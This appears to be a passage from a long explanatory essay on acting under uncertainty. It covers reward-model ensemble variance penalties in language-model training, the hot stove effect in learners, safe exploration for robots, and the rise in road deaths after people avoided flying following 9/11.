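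Using the lowest score prevents overestimation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate. However, one model's overly low score can make a good answer rank below a worse one. An answer with scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 ranks below an answer with five scores of 2, while the variance penalty gives the first answer 4.3 and the second 2. The lowest score also falls as the ensemble grows. With normally distributed errors, it is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean for five models and 2.5 for a hundred.

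An ensemble also takes extra memory and computing time, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks to estimate the same uncertainty with less of both.

### How much identically trained models disagree

Banerjee and Gopalan measured the disagreement on open data. They partly trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, using about 50,000 human comparisons. They then froze its main body and trained ten separate output layers on the same data. This effectively gave them ten reward models that processed an answer identically up to the output layer but could score it differently.

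The ten reward models scored answers that people had preferred in four public collections covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged above 4 in every collection. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, and by the formula above, a 2-point lead corresponds to winning 88% of comparisons.

Some of this disagreement could have been harmless, because adding 3 to all of a model's scores doesn't change its preferences. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore also looked at the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, where any constant cancels out. The ten models differed substantially on that gap too.

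The figures don't come from a survey of reward models that companies have released. They may also understate the uncertainty, because ten models with a shared body probably disagree less than ten models trained separately from the start.

### Moving less where the models disagree

The same two researchers proposed a different use for the variance. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. For each answer, the penalty is proportional to

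ln(current probability / starting probability).

Banerjee and Gopalan multiply this by a measure of the reward models' disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the variance. The penalty for doubling an answer's probability is then 0.69 points if the variance is 1 and 2.77 if it is 4. An answer that is as likely as it was at the start gets no penalty, however much the models disagree about it. So the answer with scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 12 keeps its mean of 8, but making it more likely brings a larger penalty than it would if the models disagreed less.

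Training can leave the language model no better than it was at the start. They prove that the chance of this is never higher with the variance-weighted limit than with the ordinary one, provided that the cautious model is not allowed to move further than the ordinary one. The proof assumes that each score equals the true value plus a normally distributed error, independent of the errors on other answers. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a reward model that overrates one long answer will probably overrate other long answers.

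An example illustrates the idea with three possible answers, the worst of which also has the most uncertain score. Ordinary training ended below the starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for cautious training. This choice of answers favours caution. If the most uncertain answer were the best one, caution would delay the improvement.

Both papers tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and used a larger reward model as the judge of true quality. Each figure describes the average quality of models from repeated training runs:

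| Test | Training | Mean quality | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 40 runs each | ordinary | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 2024, 40 runs each | cautious | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 2025, 80 runs each | ordinary | 0.31 | 0.076 |
| 2025, 80 runs each | cautious | 0.34 | 0.012 |

The cautious method reduced the variance between runs in both tests, but in 2024 it also lost most of the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.19. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious runs would have ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 27% of the ordinary runs, because the cautious runs' mean was so close to 0.19. In 2025 the two methods' means were statistically indistinguishable, and the share of runs below the starting model fell from 29% with the ordinary method to 5% with the cautious one.

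Banerjee and colleagues ran six more tests on two newer language models. They replaced the ensemble with a large language model, which they asked for the range of ratings, from 1 to 100, that a diverse population would give a text's style. The share of runs below the starting model fell in all six tests. The largest reduction was from 36% to 7%, and the three smallest were from 48% to 41% and, twice, from 29% to 24%. The paper reports all three of these smallest reductions as statistically significant, but with 80 runs of each kind, a standard test gives p-values of around 0.2.

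These six tests are also weak evidence about ignorance. The range represents differences in taste between people, and the experimenters defined the true score as its midpoint, so the errors were symmetric by construction and did not tend to inflate the scores of bad answers.

### A rally car with five opinions

Reward models give single numbers, but an agent can also learn an ensemble of models that each predict the whole distribution of its return. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used such an ensemble to train a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive fast off-road. The ensemble captures both terms of the law of total variance. The spread within each member's prediction represents chance, such as a bump that may or may not flip the car, and disagreement between members represents ignorance.

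Suppose a return of 10 means a clean run, a return of 0 means a crash, and two ensembles each have five members. In the first, every member predicts a 10% chance of a crash. In the second, four members predict no crash and the fifth predicts a 50% chance.

| Ensemble | Chance of a crash, averaged over members | Variance within members | Variance between members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree on 10% | 10% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
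| One predicts 50%, four predict 0% | 10% | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The car maximises the CVaR of the members' predictions pooled into one distribution. For the worst 10%, this CVaR is 0 for both ensembles. If the car calculated each member's CVaR separately and averaged them, the second ensemble would score 8, because four members predict no danger. Pooling gives much more influence to the one member that predicts danger. Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated rollover in which only one member predicted the danger, and the mean return stayed high while the CVaR dropped.

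Ensemble members trained on the same driving data tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the car avoids unfamiliar situations without anyone listing them. The car also starts with a low speed limit, which rises only as the ensemble's uncertainty about faster driving falls. Without a mechanism like this, avoiding unfamiliar situations could keep the car from learning about them.

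In simulation, they counted rollovers over 250,000 training steps and measured the final speed:

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Without the estimate of ignorance | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.6 |
| Without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.9 | 152 | 4.7 |
| Standard method, no risk measure | 287 | 5.9 | 363 | 4.2 |

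The second row still uses CVaR, so the drop from 122 rollovers to 69 comes from adding the estimate of ignorance. Caution didn't slow the car here, probably because crashes disrupt learning. But the car drove much more slowly when CVaR covered only the worst 5% of outcomes or less.

The real car failed twice during training, compared with four times under a standard method, and reached 3.3 metres per second instead of 2.9. Neither failure happened above 2 metres per second, while two of the four under the standard method did. These counts are too small to be strong evidence alone, but they are consistent with the simulation.

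### Variance across objectives

Scores for one answer can also differ because they measure different things. A medical answer might be accurate and clearly written but leave out a warning. If five judges each score a different quality, such as accuracy, clarity or completeness, they can all be right. The variance of their scores then reflects the answer's uneven quality rather than the judges' ignorance.

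Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, argue that averaging such scores leads to constraint neglect, where a strong result on one criterion hides a failure on another. Their method first puts the criteria on a common scale by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. If Z is an answer's standardised score on a criterion, the combined score is

−(1/k) × ln(average of exp(−kZ) over the criteria).

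This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility again, with criteria in place of possible outcomes. When the scores differ only slightly, it roughly equals the mean minus k/2 times the variance. It approaches the mean as k approaches 0 and the lowest score as k becomes very large.

Unlike a score with the variance penalty, this combined score never falls when one of the individual scores rises. With k = 0.6, which matches a penalty of 0.3, the first three rows of five scores above would get 7, 3.4 and 7.4, so the answer with the 12 now ranks above the one with five 7s. High scores on some criteria also can't fully make up for a very low score on another, because the combined score is at most ln(number of criteria)/k above the lowest score. For ten criteria and k = 2, that limit is 1.15 standard deviations.

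Montero and colleagues trained language models of three sizes on medical questions. Another language model checked each answer against 5 to 17 criteria, and the test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking schemes. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave these averages over five training runs:

| How the criteria were combined | Best point in training | End of training |
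|---|---|---|
| Mean of standardised scores | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Mean − variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Lowest score | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |

The main benefit came late in training, when the model trained on the mean had lost most of its gains. At its best point, RVPO was only slightly ahead of training on a judge's single overall score. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the plain variance penalty did about as well as RVPO, scoring 0.215 at its best and 0.160 at the end, compared with 0.214 and 0.152. The results are also sensitive to k. In single runs at that size, raising k gradually from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave a final score of 0. The researchers chose the first schedule using the same benchmark, without a separate set of questions for tuning.

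Montero and colleagues warn that the method may amplify an unreliable criterion, because a low score gets extra weight whether the answer or the judge is at fault. They tested this by flipping a random half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion, which made them worthless. That criterion got 2.1 times an equal share of the weight under the lowest-score rule and 1.2 times under RVPO. They found no detectable harm to the final HealthBench scores. The test used only the smallest model and random errors, which a language model can't learn to exploit.

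RVPO doesn't require a threshold for each criterion, so it is easier to use than a safety constraint, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum on any criterion.

### When too little variance slows learning

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "reward variance" differently, to mean the spread of one reward model's scores across the answers a language model is likely to give to a prompt. They argue that language models need enough of this variance. If all the answers score almost the same, the scores give training little basis for making some answers more likely than others.

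Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them −1, 0 and 1, and another scores them −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Both rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same accuracy, which developers usually measure by how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly. But the second reward model's variance is 10,000 times lower. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it is about 22 times higher for the second reward model.

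One experiment tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. It compared five imperfect reward models with a sixth, made by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, and the language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even raised true quality faster than training on the true scores.

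Across these reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. With so few reward models, the exact numbers don't mean much. Variance also speeds up learning when the reward is wrong. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise as much. Longer training on imperfect scores could eventually lower true quality.

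This doesn't conflict with penalising disagreement, because the variance between answers and the variance between reward models can change independently. If five reward models all score one answer 7 and another 3, they separate the answers clearly and agree about each one. If one reward model scores both answers 10 and another scores both 4, they disagree about each answer, but neither separates the two. A developer would want large differences between answers and little disagreement about each one.

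A penalty on disagreement can still remove the differences that the language model learns from. Suppose all five reward models score answer A as 5, while answer B gets 3, 8, 8, 8 and 13. B has a mean of 8 and a variance of 10, so a penalty of 0.3 times the variance lowers its score to 5, and training then favors neither answer. This is useful if B's high scores are errors, but if B is better, the language model doesn't learn to prefer it. New human comparisons between answers like A and B could show which is the case.

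## A learner that stops trying a risky option

New comparisons can settle a disagreement between reward models, but a learner that chooses its own trials may never collect them, because one bad result can put it off an option for good. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove won't jump on a hot one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and showed that learning by repeating successes leads to a bias against risky and new options. People and organisations that look risk averse may therefore have no particular dislike of risk.

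### Half the learners quit after one trial

Suppose a risky option pays +12 or −10 with equal chance, so its mean is +1, and a safe option always pays 0. A learner starts with the risky option and permanently abandons it as soon as the average payoff it has observed falls below 0.

| Results so far | Probability | Average | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50% | −10 | drops it after one trial |
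| +12, −10, −10 | 12.5% | −2.7 | drops it after three trials |
| +12, then one more +12 and one −10 in either order | 25% | +4.7 | keeps trying |
| +12, +12, +12 | 12.5% | +12 | keeps trying |

No learner drops the option on the second trial, because a win and a loss average +1. After three trials, 62.5% of learners have abandoned the better option. The share rises to about 75% after ten trials and approaches 87% in the long run.

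A learner whose first result is +12 overestimates the option by 11, but it keeps trying the option and its estimate moves towards the true mean. If the first result is −10, the learner underestimates the option by 11 and never gets another result to correct the mistake. *The Hot Stove Effect* (Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, 2023) gives restaurants as an everyday example. People go back to the ones they liked and so find out if the first good meal was a fluke, but they don't go back to the others.

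Avoidance protects the learner from further losses of 10, but it also keeps the learner from discovering that its belief is mistaken. The learner's ignorance variance stops shrinking, and it gives up an average of 1 per trial.

The spread of the payoffs causes the problem. An option that pays 0 or 2 with equal chance also has a mean of +1, but no learner would ever drop it. Judging too early makes learners more likely to drop the risky option. When they can quit after any trial, 75% drop it, but only about 38% would if they had to complete ten trials before deciding.

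### Trying less often is enough

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a milder form of the bias remains when a learner tries a disappointing option less often instead of stopping altogether. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples the option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff is positive but only once more if it is negative. It then averages all the payoffs.

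Suppose the first two payoffs average +1, for a total of 2. The next ten add 0 on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more payoff follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but fewer later payoffs dilute a bad start. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

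If the learner takes k payoffs first, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the bias is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a payoff. The bias is therefore proportional to the spread. With σ = 5 instead of 1, the average belief is −0.705. It disappears when h equals l, and it fades as the total number of trials grows.

Denrell finds that a Bayesian learner, which allows for the size of its sample, has no bias on average if it starts from a correct description of how options vary and updates it by the rules of probability. Yet if the payoffs and starting beliefs are normally distributed, and good early results lead to more trials, most such learners still end up with estimates below the average value of the options. A minority have larger errors in the other direction, which offset the low estimates on average.

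Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered, because such a learner takes longer to give up on an option. It also takes longer to give up on options that really are bad.

### Two unmarked buttons

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, looked for the effect in 42 students in Kyoto. In each of three problems, each student chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. They were not told what the buttons could pay, and they saw only the payoff from the button they had just pressed. The last two columns give the share of presses on the button with the higher mean payoff, in this experiment and in earlier ones by Barron and Erev.

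| Higher-mean button | Other button | Fujikawa | Barron and Erev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 (mean 3.2) | always 3 | 48% | 63% |
| 4 with probability 0.2 (mean 0.8) | 3 with probability 0.25 (mean 0.75) | 55% | 51% |
| 32 with probability 0.1 (mean 3.2) | always 3 | 22% | 28% |

People also rely on small samples, which often contain no rare outcomes. In the first problem, this makes the risky button more attractive, because it pays more than the other button 80% of the time, while the hot stove effect makes it less attractive. Fujikawa interprets the near-even split to mean that the two roughly cancel out, and concludes that the hot stove effect is stronger than the earlier experiments suggested. In the third problem, both push people towards the sure 3, so we can't tell from the 22% how much each contributes.

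The students' individual figures only partly fit the hot stove effect. In the first problem, three students pressed the higher-mean button once in 400 trials, and the effect would explain this if that press paid nothing. But two others never pressed it, so a bad result can't have put them off. In the third problem, 20 of the 42 students pressed the risky button fewer than 20 times. Ten presses have a 35% chance of paying nothing, so some of these students may have given up without seeing the 32.

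A cleaner test would have included a group of students who also saw what the other button would have paid. They could have kept learning about a button without pressing it, which would have removed the hot stove effect but left the reliance on small samples.

The online summary *Hot Stove Effect* also describes suggestive evidence from outside the laboratory, in work by Dittmar and Duchin on chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but these managers may also have learned something true about debt.

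In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev found that participants sometimes explored too little and sometimes too much, and that they responded most to what usually happened when they tried something new. Someone who learns this way could keep trying new things that usually go well but occasionally do serious harm.

### Risk aversion that nobody programmed

The same mechanism affects software. Epsilon-greedy, a widely used learning rule, tracks the average reward from each action. With probability 1 − ε it picks the action with the highest average, and with probability ε it picks an action at random. The rule doesn't take variance into account, but Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that it can come to choose the less variable of two actions with the same expected reward almost every time.

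The theorem requires the exploration rate ε to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity over time, as 1/t does. It also requires one of the best actions to give a fixed reward and the others to have continuous rewards that are symmetric around their means. Under these conditions, the probability that epsilon-greedy picks the fixed action over an equally good risky one approaches 1. The result also holds for a risky action that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability.

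To see why, suppose ε is constant at 0.1, the safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the risky one gives +1 or −1. While the risky action's total reward is positive, the algorithm picks it 95% of the time, so the total changes quickly. While the total is negative, the algorithm picks it only 5% of the time, so the total tends to stay negative for a long time.

Each play of the risky action adds 0 to its total on average, so the total must average 0. The algorithm plays the action 19 times as often when its total is positive as when it is negative, so positive totals spread about √19, or 4.4, times as far from 0. For the average to stay at 0, positive totals must be 4.4 times as rare, which means that the risky action is ahead about 19% of the time. The algorithm therefore chooses it about 22% of the time, although neither action is better, and how often it does so falls towards zero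 as ε shrinks.

In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the algorithm was still risk averse when every action had noisy payoffs, but no longer perfectly so. It also favoured the action with a fixed payoff over a risky one with asymmetric payoffs.

Unlike the learner that quits for good, epsilon-greedy never stops exploring entirely, so it eventually identifies an action that is strictly better. But in one simulation, it favoured a safe action with a reward of 0 for a long initial period, even though the risky action gave a reward anywhere between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1. Haupt and Narayanan worry about lenders in particular, because a lender that rejects an applicant never sees whether that person would have repaid. Such an algorithm could turn down people with variable credit histories even when they are as likely to repay as others. Haupt and Narayanan infer this from the theorem and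 don't test it on loan data.

They propose two corrections. One divides each reward by the square root of the algorithm's probability of choosing that action. In the example, a reward from an action that had a 5% chance of being chosen counts about 4.4 times as much as one from an action that had a 95% chance, which cancels the difference in speed between the two sides. They prove that this removes the risk aversion when there are two actions with a mean reward of zero, one of which has a fixed reward, and exploration declines more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed with three actions or when exploration fell as fast as 1/t.

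Dividing by the full probability is the standard way to remove the bias from the estimates, but it overcorrects and makes the algorithm risk seeking.

### Treating uncertainty as a reason to try

The other correction gives a bonus to actions that the algorithm has rarely tried. It scores each action by

average reward + ρ√(ln t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. An untried action has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries everything at least once. This is an upper confidence bound method: the score is roughly the highest mean that the action could plausibly have, given the results so far. Researchers call the general idea optimism in the face of uncertainty.

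Haupt and Narayanan show that the bonus makes epsilon-greedy neutral between any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. In their simulations, a ρ of 2 worked well, while 0.02 was too small.

The bonus brings the unlucky learner back to the option that pays +12 or −10. Suppose ρ = 10, to suit the larger payoffs, and the learner knows that the safe option pays 0, so that option needs no bonus. After a loss in the first round, the risky option scores −10. Two rounds later its score is −10 + 10√(ln 3) = +0.5, so the learner tries it again in round 4. A second loss delays the next attempt until round 9, and a third until round 22.

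Each further loss multiplies the wait before the next try by about 2.7. If the option lost 10 every time, the learner would try it only ten times in the first 22,000 rounds and lose 100 in total. The learner can therefore avoid dismissing a good option after one bad result without losing much.

An agent that learns from a fixed record subtracts a margin for uncertainty from its value estimates rather than adding one. A developer who penalises disagreement among reward models does the same. Subtracting makes sense when the agent can't collect more data to correct an overestimate, but if another trial will correct it, adding a margin makes sense instead.

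### Trials that nobody survives

The obvious objection is that the confidence-bound calculation assumes the same options will be available in the next round whatever happens in this one, and some trials cannot be repeated. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which can't recover on its own after a crash.

Suppose an option pays 12 in 99% of trials and destroys the robot in the other 1%. The robot has a 9.6% chance of being destroyed within ten trials and a 63% chance within a hundred. Until that happens, every result is 12, so the robot's average does not reflect the danger. Optimism makes this worse by steering the robot towards whatever it knows least about. García and Fernández criticize R-max, an optimistic method that gives unknown states the highest possible value, on the grounds that unknown situations are often the dangerous ones.

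Testing also takes many trials when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that the chance of destruction per trial is below one in a thousand, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true chance were one in a thousand, that many trials would destroy three robots on average. A manufacturer might accept this loss for cheap drones, but a single robot can't learn about its own destruction by trial and error, and nobody should run the test with passengers on board.

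Quitting after one bad result isn't always a mistake. A learner with savings of 1,000 can afford to lose 10 to learn about an option, but if the bad result nearly ruined the learner, the next trial may ruin it.

### Exploring with outside help

Safe exploration aims to keep the learning while avoiding the worst trials. When the danger is the size of the loss, limiting the stakes may be enough. Someone who can lose at most 100 could try the +12 or −10 option ten times at full stakes, and would wrongly reject it about 38% of the time. At a tenth of the stakes, they could try it a hundred times, and would wrongly reject it only about 18% of the time. This works only if the option behaves the same way at small stakes as at full stakes. The rally car's rising speed limit relied on a similar idea, but a slow lap gives little information about how a car handles at high speed.

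Other methods bring in knowledge from outside. García and Fernández describe three main ways to do this:

- *Prior knowledge.* The learner starts from a policy that already works. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition began with copies of error-free teacher policies and allowed only slight changes to them.
- *Demonstrations.* A teacher performs the task, and the learner builds a model of the machine from the recordings. It then works out a policy from that model before it touches the controls. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this approach for helicopters, and the learner can end up better than its teacher.
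- *Advice.* The learner asks a teacher what to do when it is unsure, or the teacher steps in when it sees trouble.

The first two give the learner no guidance for situations its teacher never covered, and it will meet such situations as soon as it tries to improve on what it was given.

Advice can fill this gap if the learner asks at the right moment. An early method asked for help when all available actions seemed about equally valuable. This works poorly in a maze, where one wrong step makes little difference and the values are nearly equal everywhere. García and Fernández's method compared the current situation with ones the learner had already passed through safely, and handed control to the teacher once the difference exceeded a threshold. They found that this could be too late to prevent damage, so they later had the teacher step in gradually more as the learner approached unfamiliar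 situations. If the teacher decides when to step in, they have to watch constantly, and people are inconsistent about what they consider dangerous.

Optimism can still be useful within limits. Moldovan and Abbeel gave their agent a bonus for uncovering unknown states, but let it choose only among policies that left it able to return to its starting state with a chosen probability. But the agent needs some knowledge of how the world works to judge whether it will be able to return.

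García and Fernández conclude that no method can completely avoid undesirable situations in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge. A learner that starts without such knowledge has to enter an error state before it can label that state as an error. If a robot faces two identical switches, one that starts a pump and one that causes an explosion, no rule gives it better than an even chance of pressing the pump switch first.

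The learner could decline to press either, but it would need outside knowledge to be sure that doing nothing is safe. For example, a helicopter that has never flown can stay on the ground, but once it is in the air, it will crash if it does nothing.

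## Travellers who avoided flying and a robotaxi that pulled over

A helicopter that stays on the ground harms nobody, but someone who declines a dangerous way of travelling often still has to travel. If A is the avoided action and B is whatever takes its place, avoidance changes the total risk by

risk of B − risk of A.

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and some of them drove instead. Researchers still disagree about how many deaths the extra driving caused.

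### One flight against one drive

*Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003) estimates the risks of dying while flying and while driving. Between 1992 and 2001, 433 passengers died on domestic flights of ten major US airlines, including 232 on the hijacked planes, which is 78.6 deaths per billion passengers on a nonstop flight. The driving estimate covers only drivers on rural interstate highways, the safest roads, where 1,511 died in 2000, or 4.4 per billion kilometres. Driving the length of an average nonstop flight, 1,157 kilometres, therefore had a risk of 5,091 deaths per billion trips.

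A traveller who drove instead of flying therefore raised their risk of death by 5,091 − 79 = 5,012 per billion trips, or about 5 in a million. Driving was 65 times as risky as flying. The gap is smaller on short trips, because the risk of driving grows with distance while most of the risk of flying comes from takeoff and landing. The two risks are equal at 18 kilometres, which is too short a distance for anyone to fly.

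In the autumn of 2001, nobody knew whether more attacks would follow. But by the same figures, flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if attacks on that scale had happened about once a month for ten years.

Flying does look worse on one measure. Suppose a million people make the average trip, every plane crash kills all 102 passengers on board, and each driver travels alone:

| How they travel | Expected deaths | Variance of the death toll | Chance that anyone dies |
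|---|---|---|---|
| All fly | 0.08 | 8.0 | under 0.1% |
| All drive | 5.1 | 5.1 | 99.4% |

Flying has the higher variance because a single plane crash can kill everyone on board. A planner who minimised the variance of the death toll would put everyone on the road, which would kill about five people.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, calls unlikely events that kill many people at once "dread risks". He notes that people tend to avoid them but react much less to a similar number of deaths spread over a longer period.

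### How many more people died on the roads?

The psychologist David Myers made an early forecast in *Do We Fear the Right Things?* (2001). He estimated that if Americans flew 20% less and drove half the miles they no longer flew, they would spend 2% more time in motor vehicles and about 800 more people would die in a year.

Gigerenzer made the first estimate from actual deaths in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). He compared the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000 and found 353 extra road deaths, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*.

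His 2006 paper extended the count to a year. He again used the average for 1996 to 2000 as the baseline, but raised it by nine fatal crashes a month because 2001 had been running slightly above it before the attacks. There were 317 more fatal crashes than this baseline between October and December 2001, and another 1,188 between January and September 2002. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so the 1,505 extra crashes amount to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people he counts as killed on the four planes.

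In the five years before the attacks, monthly totals ranged from about 2,500 fatal crashes in February to 3,500 in August, but a given month rarely differed from its five-year average by much more than 100. In the twelve months after the attacks, every month was above its average, and most were higher than the same month in any of those five years.

To connect the deaths with flying, Gigerenzer looked at how far people drove. Each figure is the change from the same months a year earlier:

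| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The jump on rural interstates is what one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. But the table doesn't support his conclusion that traffic, like fatal crashes, returned to normal after a year. Its last row compares months with earlier ones that were already unusually busy. If traffic normally grew by 0.9% a year, a return to normal would have appeared as a fall of about 1% on all roads and more than 2% on rural interstates. When the extra deaths stopped, people were apparently still driving more than the old trend predicted.

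Other researchers question whether driving rose more than usual. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 analysis by Su and colleagues, who found that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970. The autumn of 2001 was ordinary by that standard. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where alcohol and drug citations for drivers also rose, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Their test of miles driven compared only nine monthly figures, three from each of three years, so it could easily have missed a real increase.

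Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with state-by-state data. Ayton and colleagues report that miles driven per inhabitant rose by 27.2 a month in the autumn of 2001, compared with an average of 9.9 in the previous five years. The rise was largest where people had plenty of highways and cars, and was only weakly related to distance from New York. Deaths rose with miles driven and not with closeness to New York, which stress alone does not easily explain.

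*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to the 2004 paper, objects that national totals don't show whether the people in the fatal crashes would otherwise have flown. State data don't identify who died either, so settling the question would require records of individual victims.

Deonandan and Backwell (2011), in *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, looked only at the last 20 days of September and found no significant increase in deaths from 2000 to 2001. This is weak evidence against Gigerenzer, whose estimates begin in October. The paper also lists 5,432 people who died at the scene in those 20 days of 2001 and 2,295 who died later, a rate of about 140,000 deaths a year. But it gives the annual total as 42,000 to 44,000, so at least one of the two figures must be a count of something else.

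### A larger estimate with a different cause

Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, estimated a much larger number, 1,018 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001. They assumed that, without the attacks, the year-on-year change in road deaths seen earlier in 2001 would have continued.

Their 1,018 extra deaths put the total 9% above what they expected, so they must have expected about 11,300 deaths. Gigerenzer's estimate of 353 is lower by 665, which is about 6% of 11,300. A small disagreement about how many people would have died anyway can therefore make the two estimates differ by a factor of three.

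Sivak and Flannagan also found that the locations of the extra deaths didn't fit a simple switch from flying to driving. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports that local roads accounted for 45% of the increase. Traffic on rural interstates was 4% above the projection, but deaths there were only 1% above it. If business travellers had driven alone instead of flying, driver deaths would have risen relative to passenger deaths, but they didn't. Sivak and Flannagan suggest that families took more leisure trips by car.

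The flight data allow a rough check on these claims. The ten airlines in the American Scientist analysis carried about 551 million passengers a year, counting each leg of a journey separately. Passenger numbers in the last quarter of 2001 were 18% lower than a year earlier, a drop of about 25 million. If all of these passengers had driven the same distance alone on a rural interstate, about 126 drivers would have died and about two deaths in the air would have been avoided.

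The estimate of 126 deaths would rise if it included other people killed in the same crashes and trips on more dangerous roads. But many of the missing passengers must have stayed at home, which would lower it. It is therefore plausible that switching from flying to driving directly caused deaths in the low hundreds. Most of the 1,018 deaths need another explanation, such as more local driving, worse driving or a projection that was too low.

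### Where the risk went

Flying was equally safe for everyone who gave it up, but their alternatives differed in risk. A family that cancelled its holiday avoided the risk of the flight and took on almost no new risk, while a family that drove took on a larger risk than the one it avoided. By the figures above, if one in 65 of the people who stopped flying drove instead and the others stayed at home, the drivers' added risk would cancel out the reduction in risk for everyone else.

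Some of the risk also fell on people who had never planned to fly. Sivak and Flannagan found that pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. A traveller who compares only their own risks of driving and flying leaves these people out.

The best evidence for avoidance comes from Spain. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 190 people in March 2004, people travelled less by train for two months. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no accompanying increase in road deaths, and highway traffic fell. Gigerenzer offers several possible reasons: Spaniards rely less on cars, public transport was good enough for people to return to it quickly, and decades of terrorism had made another attack less shocking.

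In July 2005, bombs on three Underground trains and a bus in London killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used data from earlier years to predict travel and casualty numbers. In the nine months after the bombings, Underground journeys were 7.1% below the prediction, and counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% above it. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were killed or injured than predicted, an excess of 15.4%, but car casualties didn't rise.

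The estimate of 214 excess casualties may be somewhat too high, because cycling casualties were already 2.8% above the prediction in the first half of the year. If the prediction was too low by the same proportion in the second half, the excess was about 175.

Ayton and colleagues also quote death rates per billion trips in London for 2004. They show how much the result of avoiding the Underground depends on what people do instead:

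| Avoided | Replacement | Risk of A | Risk of B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | bicycle | 9.4 | 152.7 | +143.3 |
| Underground | bus | 9.4 | 4.9 | −4.5 |
| Average nonstop flight | driving the same distance | 79 | 5,091 | +5,012 |

The Underground figure overstates the risk to an ordinary passenger, because most deaths there are suicides or follow deliberate trespass on the line. Switching to a bicycle therefore increased the risk by a little more than the table shows, and switching to a bus may not have reduced it.

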